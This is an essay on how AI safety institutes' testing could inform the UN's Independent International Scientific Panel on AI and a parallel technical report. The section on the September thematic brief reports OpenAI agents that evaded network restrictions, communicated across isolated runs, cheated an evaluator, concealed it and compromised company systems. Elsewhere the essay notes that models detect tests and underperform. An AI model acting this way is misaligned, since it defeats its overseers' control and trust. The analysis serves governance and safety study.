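# How AI safety institutes' research could feed a UN-led scientific assessment of AI risk

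## The bodies involved and why a shared assessment is wanted

A scientific assessment is a report that reviews existing research, without new experiments, to judge what it shows about a subject and where experts agree or disagree. Governments use such reports to decide on matters that few officials could judge for themselves, such as climate change. Two international assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) now exist, one written by a United Nations panel of 40 experts and the other by a team whose mandate goes back to a 2023 summit in Britain. But the companies that build the most advanced AI and a few national institutes that test it have much of the most detailed knowledge about it, some of which is confidential. Diplomats and researchers disagree about how the institutes' findings should reach a UN-led assessment and what would lead countries everywhere to accept the result.

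Few people can test the most advanced AI systems, and they work for a small number of countries, but those systems affect people everywhere. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel, 2026), over a billion people use conversational AI each week. The same report found that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world, and that 91% of notable models came from private firms. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the leading models.

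The well-equipped countries also have gaps in their knowledge. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards may not fit how people in a given place use the technology. The UN Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages. A tester in London could easily miss such a scam. An assessment that drew only on countries with their own testers would therefore cover some dangers well and others poorly.

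### Frontier models and who gets to test them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. One example is Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US company Anthropic had ready in the autumn of 2026.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British government set one up after the 2023 summit, and it is now called the AI Security Institute. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and their potential for misuse. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The word "institute" below covers all such bodies, whatever their official names.

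An institute's findings are valuable because it has access to models, or to information about them, that the public lacks. It may, for example, test a model before release or with its safeguards off. That access can be withdrawn, as happened with Mythos 5.1. The broadcaster LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to withhold new models from the British institute, and that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. On 11 October 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. LBC credited the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A foreign government's request was thus enough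 to cut one of the best-known institutes off from a frontier model, and any assessment that relied on the institute would have lacked its findings on that model.

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, is an example of a scientific assessment. It covers an incident that ran between May and July of that year. AI agents, which are software that uses tools to pursue goals on its own, were undergoing cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They got past network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, an online AI platform. No human directed the individual steps.

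The UN Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The Panel's knowledge of events inside OpenAI therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose and what METR could establish. Scientific assessments by definition use evidence that others have gathered, but in this field very few groups gather it.

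### The UN Panel, the Safety Report and the Network

The UN Secretary-General recommends the UN Panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they produce one annual report, plus thematic briefs when they think a subject calls for one. The report must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so it informs governments' decisions without recommending which to take. The mandate excludes military AI. The resolution gives the UN Panel no power to require data or access from companies or governments. The UN Panel synthesises and analyses "existing research" and can consult outside experts informally.

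The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, has a narrower subject. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI and leaves broader concerns, such as human rights, to assessments like the UN Panel's. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Like the UN Panel, the writers make no policy recommendations. Their mandate comes from the governments that met at one summit, and the countries that nominate advisers are a small minority of UN members.

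The third body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), mainly develops common methods and does not write assessments. Its members are institutes, not appointed experts, and they come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dates from 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. When the members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just finished their first guidance document on how to run and compare evaluations, which the UK institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network does not represent the whole world, since China and Latin American countries are not members and Kenya is the only member from Africa.

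The UN Panel and the Safety Report are formally separate, but they share people and evidence. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report for some of its central statements about testing and governance. There is therefore already an informal channel to a UN document from the Safety Report, which has an institute in its secretariat, though it carries only public information.

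### From Bletchley to Geneva, 2023 to 2026

Two lines of work led to the present arrangement. One began in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the attending governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. This led to the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The other line of work took place at the UN, where a High-Level Advisory Body convened by Secretary-General António Guterres spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, it concluded that the discussion needed a scientifically grounded factual basis and recommended a panel to supply one. Member states took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The compact committed them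 to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting at which the panel presents its report. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting the terms for both.

Consensus had broken down by the time of the appointments, which went to a vote in February 2026. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and their terms began on 12 February. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres promised that the new body would let all member states, "regardless of their technological capacity", take part on an equal footing.

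The UN Panel first met on 3 March and released its report on 1 July, less than four months later. Minkara, writing beforehand, had expected the first annual report at that point. The UN Panel instead titled its report *Preliminary Report* and said in its press release of 1 July 2026 that the first comprehensive report would come in 2027. "Preliminary" seems a fair description of what 40 people who had just begun working together could do in that time. The first Global Dialogue discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

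The thematic brief on the OpenAI incident came out before the full report, as an advance unedited version, on 21 September, while world leaders gathered in New York. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI that week, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He argued that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks and credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the follow-up will fall to his successor.

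The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, Resolution 79/325 allows it to decide whether to continue the UN Panel's terms of reference. By then the UN Panel may have published only one comprehensive report.

### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments give the same reason for existing, which they call the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a choice between two errors, which arises because AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel puts more weight on the second error, because the evidence may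 come too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That was his own advice, which the UN Panel's mandate would not have allowed it to give.

An assessment of AI can become outdated quickly. The UN Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that pace holds for a year, the length grows by a factor of between $2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$ and $2^{12/4} = 8$ from one annual report to the next. Task length is only one measure, and it doesn't directly measure danger, but last year's report still describes noticeably weaker systems. The UN Panel addresses this problem with thematic briefs, and the first appeared about two months after the incident it described had ended.

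Evidence about AI risk is slow to arrive for reasons that publishing more often would not fix. Some tests stop being informative because models score almost perfectly on them. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which Bengio and colleagues list as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder. Dangerous abilities could then go unnoticed until a model is in use. Better testing methods may help with these problems, but no new committee will.

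Another part of the delay comes from evidence not being shared, rather than from the difficulty of the science. Developers know their systems from the inside, design most of the safety tests and, apart from some legally required disclosures, decide what to pass on. Government experts, the UN Panel writes, "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Institutes with privileged access see more than other governments do, but much less of what they see reaches a ministry in Nairobi or Lima, let alone the public. A shared assessment cannot produce evidence that nobody has, but it could share existing evidence with the many people who must now make decisions without it. The case for bringing the institutes into a UN-led assessment rests largely on reducing this delay.

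Pooling would also help the countries that do have institutes. According to the brief on the OpenAI incident, AI failures can cross national borders, and no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Trust is another reason for a shared assessment. A country that cannot test a frontier model has to rely on others to tell it what the model can do. If that information comes from the government of the developer's host country or a close ally, other countries may reasonably question that government's motives. According to Mila, Bengio and Ressa have described the *Preliminary Report* as a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the handful of countries that develop AI.

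None of this resolves the dilemma. In its brief, the UN Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of human control over AI is or when it might happen, so governments that accept the brief in full could still disagree about whether to act now.

### Five views and two questions

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in June 2026 that scientific bodies of this kind depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for enough freedom from politics to be believed. He wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the institution loses authority when this balance fails. People who want institute research to inform a global assessment disagree about how to balance the two needs, and some would rather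 the UN were not involved.

- Supporters of a single UN panel would leave the whole assessment to independent scientists whom the General Assembly has appointed.
- Others want a separate technical report to continue alongside the UN's, because a smaller and more specialised effort can follow frontier risks more closely.
- A more intergovernmental model would have government delegates help to write the report and approve its summary, so that they find it harder to disown afterwards.
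- Under a division of labour, national institutes would gather the evidence and the UN would assemble it.
- Opponents of a UN role think that the work belongs elsewhere, and their position raises the problem of whether any process can succeed without the United States or China.

The choice among these depends on whether findings that an institute must keep confidential can support a report that anyone may read and check. It also depends on what would count as global adoption. It may be enough for governments to formally receive or welcome a report, or they may have to endorse or approve it. It is also an open question how much any of those steps matters if governments do not then use the report.

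## The case for one UN panel of independent scientists

Supporters of a single UN panel believe that governments need a description of AI that even rivals would accept, and that only scientists independent of them all can write it. Guterres made this case to the UN Panel's members at their first meeting, as reported in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. He told them that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone, and that in his long political career he had seen how quickly fear takes hold when facts are missing or distorted. He said their work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", and he treated growing tension between countries as a reason to hurry.

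Most of the argument rests on independence. Guterres wanted assessments that were independent of every government, company and institution, explicitly including the UN. A month earlier, according to the UN transcript of a press conference, he had described a reliable body "that doesn't serve the interests of any country". On this view, Chinese and American officials don't need to trust each other's institutes as long as both trust the panel's 40 members.

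The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also argues for the panel, starting from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks that cross borders on this scale. The panel is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate to assess AI regularly. Because that mandate is scientific rather than political, the panel's findings should be comparable across regions, and the mandate should help them survive political changes. The report describes other expert groups' work as valuable but says each group covers a limited region or sector or lacks continuity.

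All of these reasons concern the Panel's standing. They don't imply that its members know more about frontier models than other experts do, and nothing in the mandate would ensure that. The Panel is the only standing UN mechanism, which still leaves plenty of room for the Safety Report, since that is outside the UN. The members want one common reference and don't ask anyone else to stop work. According to UN News, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the result as a shared scientific language for decision-makers.

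Several governments accepted the argument when the General Assembly appointed the members, though they wanted different things from the Panel. According to the Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the United Kingdom said trust in the Panel's independence and rigour was essential if people are to use its reports widely. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the initiative but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, even though members serve in a personal capacity.

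### What resolution 79/325 set up

The General Assembly allowed no more than two of the panel's 40 members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and it barred UN employees from serving. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The members listed in the Preliminary Report come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Four of the 40 members therefore come from China and the United States, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

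Governments can talk to the Panel but cannot edit its work. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, may update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The resolution does not let governments approve the Panel's wording, although developing countries had wanted a closer link during the negotiations. The Panel cannot give governments orders either. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), says the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

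The most important limit for this subject is that the members may only synthesise existing research and cannot demand more. This limit makes their work quicker. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke contrasts the Panel's annual reports with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which take six or seven years each, and those of its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, which take three.

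The exclusion of military AI has proved awkward. At the February press conference, an Al Jazeera reporter asked Guterres about the use of AI in Gaza. He replied that weaponisation was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would clarify which technologies existed and how armed forces were using them, which the resolution doesn't allow. The UN Panel left autonomous weapons out of its report and treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology in the military domain as outside its mandate. The boundary will be hard to keep, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is relevant to both terrorist and military use.

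### A report in three months

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held one three-day plenary meeting in person and more than 60 online between their first meeting and publication. The panel says the in-person meeting took place in Madrid in April 2026. Each member had declared, as a UN "expert on mission", that they would not seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

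The Panel had a funding problem before its work began. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, and in February Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting pointed out to Guterres that there were none. Guterres answered that a purpose of global interest would find funding. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain provided the money, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth originally came from technology. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

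That secretariat is small. The report lists 21 people, under Gill as coordinator. Nine of them are rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and two handle fundraising and logistics. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on the substance of the text, which was meant to stop UN officials from steering it.

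The Panel had full discretion over the content. Its members describe the report as a broad consensus, though nobody has to endorse every point in it. The text covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety, in fewer than 50 pages before the references, and it shows some signs of haste. The body of the report states that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the executive summary gives the year as 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. The reference list contains the 2026 Safety Report twice. No conclusion depends on these small slips, but a document that every government is supposed to rely on needs a slower final check than this one seems to have had.

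### What the Panel found about testing

In its section on testing, the UN Panel notes that developers design most safety tests and choose which results officials see. It compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess rigorously to a common standard. Without something similar for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

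The technical problems would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. If a test's questions and answers are public, a model may have memorised them in training, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it would do on similar questions it hasn't seen. Evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private for this reason, but outsiders then can't inspect the test. Models that recognise a test may underperform by their own choice or because someone instructed them to. Agents are even harder to test because they use tools over long tasks, and groups of them can collude or come into conflict in ways that a test of one agent would miss.

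The Panel bases its argument for deeper access on research into the internal workings of models. A model processing text produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a second, much simpler program on these to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Someone who can only type prompts and read replies cannot see the activations. For closed models, the Panel writes, independent assessment of such a program may be possible only if trusted evaluation organisations get deeper access than they have now.

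It doesn't name those organisations. National institutes are obvious candidates, and elsewhere in the report the members suggest that building national and regional institutes may help countries develop their own capacity. They are less positive about existing forums, including the Network, the AI summits and several standards bodies, which they call "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They think a UN-based platform where developers, governments and scientists could talk continuously would be a promising complement. They don't say how a test result would get from an institute to the Panel.

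### How much institute research the Panel cites

The Preliminary Report cites very little institute research. None of the 386 entries in its reference list names a government AI safety institute as its author. Three works, about 1% of the entries, appear to come wholly or partly from researchers at the UK institute. Folkerts and colleagues measured how far AI agents get in multi-step cyberattacks. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose paper is listed twice, studied what makes chatbots politically persuasive. Korbak and colleagues, a large group from many organisations, examined whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

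The Panel makes substantial use of only the persuasion study. It draws on the study in two chapters for the finding that further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting can add another 27%. The cyberattack paper supports a single sentence about tests becoming more realistic. All three papers were already public, so the Panel needed no special arrangement with the institute to use them.

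The count is a crude measure. Much of the report concerns jobs, schools, farms and languages, where nobody would expect tests of frontier models. Three further entries are editions or updates of the Safety Report, which has an institute in its secretariat. Even so, the gap matters most in the report's long box on the dangerous cyber capabilities of frontier models. Institutes test these capabilities, but the box's sources are Anthropic, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) and a Safety Report update. Anthropic alone is the named author of four entries in the reference list.

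Lack of time must be part of the explanation. The members describe wider consultation with external experts as still to come, and the Preliminary Report as preparation for it. The mandate also matters, because an institute's unpublished results are not "existing research" that readers could check. More time would help with the consultation but would not by itself get those results published.

### The September brief

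The Panel's September thematic brief on the OpenAI incident was a better test of what it can do quickly. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief describes around 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. It also draws a useful distinction for officials between two kinds of failure. An AI system may fail because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent will often help. A capable system may instead pursue a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and making it more competent can then make matters worse because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the brief treats the OpenAI case as an example of the second kind.

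Ordinary security failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response also contributed, according to the brief. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. They are more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. They also do not accept uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

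This brief, the Panel's most alarming publication so far, is careful work on a subject that governments were worried about that same week. But as Oweke had pointed out in June, thematic briefs like this one go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

Guterres backed the brief on the day it appeared and encouraged outside experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes, to engage", dpa-AFX reported. Even the chief advocate of an independent UN panel evidently doesn't expect its members to do their work without the institutes. The resolution provides only informal consultation as a way for the institutes to engage.

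### Missing rules and members with company jobs

Oweke wants the Panel to succeed, and his main complaint is that governments gave it no rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. The governments that negotiated resolution 79/325 could not agree on such rules and, in his account, settled for a vague text because it was expedient. The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore write and administer the rules themselves. The Preliminary Report describes how often the members met, but not how they selected evidence, reviewed drafts or settled disagreements.

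Oweke himself partly answers this objection by noting that the Panel, unlike its counterparts for climate and biodiversity, is free to choose its working methods and its relationship with governments. Negotiating rules might also have taken up the summer of 2026. But that defence only covers a first report. The lack of negotiated rules is also a practical problem for an institute, because its staff need to know whether the Panel would accept an unpublished finding, and who would see it, before they send anything.

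Oweke also counts four members who work mainly for large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* identifies one Panel member, Joëlle Barral, as an executive at Google DeepMind. Still, four out of 40 members cannot carry a decision alone, all members have promised to take no instructions, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build AI.

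But a promise to take no instructions doesn't cover members' salaries or shares. The September brief assessed a failure at OpenAI, a competitor of Barral's employer, Google DeepMind. On the day it came out, Barral told journalists that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Nothing suggests that her employer influenced the brief or the remark, and Ressa, an investigative journalist, made a similar point at the same event. If there were a public rule on when members step aside, readers wouldn't have to wonder about such influence.

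### Independence from donors and from states

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. They do not oppose the project, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. They say they have no evidence of capture, but they ask for the means to rule it out.

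Their case on funding is persuasive. The report names four donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and it doesn't separate cash from in-kind support. The General Assembly had called for voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names barely meets that request, and publishing the amounts would take almost no effort. A much more favorable review, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), also notes that developed countries and a foundation are paying for a body meant to serve the global South. It argues that such support should bring shared ownership as well as an agenda.

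The resolution requires candidates to disclose their private interests during nomination, but it doesn't mention making those disclosures public. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer public disclosure, along with a committee and recusal rules. Some good candidates might refuse to serve on those terms, but that risk seems worth taking because the panel's authority rests entirely on its independence.

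The critics worried that governments might filter the Panel's conclusions, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The documents are more reassuring than the critics allow, since the resolution contains no approval step and the members state that they alone decided what to include. It is less clear who sets the agenda. The Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which a powerful state could use to steer its work. The General Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's terms well before the members' three years are up. The members are therefore not wholly independent of governments, because they know that governments will soon decide whether the Panel continues.

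Tucker and colleagues' most relevant criticism for the institutes is that the Panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. One of their examples is weak, because the estimate of how fast AI systems are mastering longer tasks comes from METR, which is not a developer. The box on cyber capabilities would have been a better example. Findings from institutes would be a natural correction, because government testers don't sell models. But they would also replace some of the dependence on companies with dependence on a few governments, and a panel that had to be independent of both would need to explain how it weighed evidence from each.

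Critics also object that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements. The report lists seven areas in which science cannot yet support confident conclusions, and it sets conflicting studies side by side. For example, young US workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. But the report does not describe where the Panel's 40 members themselves disagreed, although documenting scientific disagreement is part of their mandate. The complaint that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out everyday harms is less convincing, because the report has chapters on work, human rights and children. The critics are right, though, that the Panel never explains how it ranked its topics.

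Two of the critics' remedies, publishing the Panel's evidence submissions and publishing records of its deliberations, would make it harder to use institute research. Publication would do a lot for public trust, but it would also discourage an institute from submitting anything it had promised a developer to keep confidential. The rules could make exceptions, but every exception would weaken the transparency that the critics are asking for.

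### A definition without developers

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a more basic objection to how the Panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped the word "human-defined" and no longer described autonomy as something people design. The European Union's 2024 AI Act restored the reference to design. The UN Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them.

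This matters because the Panel hopes to become the common reference, and countries without AI researchers of their own may take their concepts from it. Salvaggio fears that they will then look for faults in the machine and overlook the company behind it. His example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed" it. Salvaggio answers with an account from which a regulator can tell whom to question. He says that companies strengthened the tendency by training their models on human ratings of their replies, and that executives then released the result.

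The definition does leave this out, but the rest of the report addresses it more than Salvaggio suggests. The members call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and they name design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval. They also write that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally.

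He goes too far when he treats talk of deceptive models as a distraction from the people who build them. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned, and they worked to hide it. That behavior made the incident dangerous, and poor network isolation and monitoring let the agents get so far. An account of the incident needs to include both, as the September brief does. The 2027 report could do the same and still begin with a definition that includes the people who design, train and release these systems.

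## The case for a separate technical report alongside the UN's

A panel that covers farms, schools and human rights as well as frontier models has limited time for each. Some researchers therefore want a separate group of scientists, outside the UN, to report every year on the most advanced AI alone. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) set out a plan for this a year before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. The paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, held with the University of Oxford in July 2024. Its 24 authors don't all agree with every point in it. Two of them, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, also helped write the 2026 Safety Report, so the proposal to continue such a report comes partly from people who work on it.

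Under the plan, the UN would publish a broad report on the benefits and risks of AI every few years, and governments would be deeply involved in writing it. A separate body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text of that report, and governments might endorse its list of questions but would otherwise have no role.

Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) had already suggested a specialised panel a few days before the Bletchley summit. Their *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* describes a body inspired by the IPCC that would avoid politics as far as possible. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were among the authors. The panel would have dealt only with safety and security, and it would have protected companies'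 intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information. Safety institutes would have done research, while the panel validated evidence and spread the results. The published summary contains no role for the UN. Pouget and colleagues kept the specialised panel and added a UN report to win governments' support.

### Why one body might not manage it

Pouget and colleagues say an ideal assessment would appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards, cover every important issue and persuade policymakers around the world. They think no single organisation could do all of this, because each aim makes another harder to achieve.

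A narrow report on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. These probably include many low-income countries, as well as China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. Without such countries, the findings might not lead to any action. A broad report would interest them more, but it would take longer to write and contain more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it drew attention away from the risks.

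Keeping the report current poses a different difficulty. Official scientific reports have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed papers and data from member states. But AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review, and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. The report's writers therefore have to judge the quality of many sources on their own and deal with companies whose commercial interests may affect what they share. One suggestion is that trusted intermediaries could pass on some of the companies' data.

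Governments accept a report more readily if their delegates helped write it, but delegates slow the work down and may weaken the findings, especially where the science is uncertain.

Only this last conflict calls for two reports. A large organisation can cover many subjects by dividing its members into groups, and can recruit people who know how to judge an unreviewed paper. But scientists and delegates can't both have the final say over the same sentence. The paper proposing two reports concedes that if the world could manage only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

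### Who could host it

The technical report would need a permanent home with a lasting mandate and steady funding. Pouget and colleagues judge possible hosts by four tests:

- **Competence:** the host has the money, contacts, expertise and experience for the job.
- **Independence:** it learns from many governments and companies without any of them capturing it.
- **Robustness:** it can keep working through political and commercial disputes among its members or funders.
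- **Inclusiveness:** it attracts a wide range of countries, and at the very least those that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI.

They scored three candidates in 2024. The scores were a first indication, meant for comparing the candidates with one another.

| Test | Network of institutes | OECD | International Science Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
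| Independence | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Robustness | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Inclusiveness | Weak | Mixed | Strong |

The Network barely existed at the time, so its competence was uncertain. The British and American institutes had hired very good technical staff, but nobody could tell whether the members would manage to produce a report together. The Network's score for independence was mixed because governments had set up the institutes to check on companies independently but also paid for them. Dramatic disagreements seemed unlikely because the members were few, on friendly terms and mostly occupied with technical work. Inclusiveness was weak because most countries had no institute and would not get one soon.

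The robustness score is now the most out of date. In 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, which interfered with the work of a fellow member of the Network, and "mixed" would now be a fairer score. Doubts about competence have eased slightly because the members have finished joint guidance on evaluations, but that is a much smaller task than writing a 200-page scientific assessment. The Network is no more inclusive than it was. It has ten members, compared with the eleven (ten countries and the EU) that announced it in 2024, and China is still not a member.

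The OECD scored strongly on competence because it had long published regular expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*. It had also written influential AI principles and was testing a system for frontier developers to report how they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct. Its independence is limited because its decisions require consensus among 38 governments, which had begun to differ over advanced AI. It had recently absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which had a broader membership, but China belonged to neither.

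These scores have held up better. The 2026 Safety Report uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which suggests that the OECD can do useful technical work. The dispute over access to models was between two OECD members, so it supports the paper's caution about robustness here too.

The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from many countries, already formally convenes scientific expertise for the UN. It did best on independence and inclusiveness. But it often raises money project by project, so a dispute with a funder could put the report at risk. In 2024 it had only recently begun to do more on AI, and the authors doubted that it could deal with companies from as strong a position as a government body could.

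The Council's Antarctic research committee gives an idea of what to expect. Its scientists have produced solid findings on climate change in Antarctica, but governments have been negotiating over marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. The worry about funding now matters less in a comparison with the UN, because the UN's own Panel could not have worked without a handful of donors.

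Pouget and colleagues don't apply their minimum standard for inclusiveness very strictly. If a host must at least include the leading AI countries, China's absence rules out the Network and the OECD unless they make a special arrangement for it to take part. The International Science Council would then be the only one of the three left, if somebody paid for the work.

### How the two reports would be linked

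The UN and the host would sign a memorandum of understanding, under which the UN would publicly request the technical report each year and explain how it intended to use it. Each side could become a member or observer of the other, and they could hold joint events and share some advisers, experts or staff. This arrangement would give the UN a source with more technical depth than it could easily produce itself, and give the report standing with governments that had no part in writing it.

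The proposal puts as much weight on keeping the two reports separate in some ways as on linking them. The technical report should not have to wait for a UN process, and nobody should press the two teams to harmonise their findings. The UN should also avoid using the technical report as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that felt excluded might then reject the UN's report too.

A good outside report may not need a memorandum. The British government commissioned the Stern Review, a 2006 analysis of the economics of climate change, and the UN drew on it without formal coordination. But one success doesn't show how often this happens, and a formal request would at least oblige the UN to consider the technical report every year.

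### The Safety Report as a working example

Much of this technical report already exists in the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned that report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Office of the report's Chair. The British state owns the copyright, but anyone may reuse the text.

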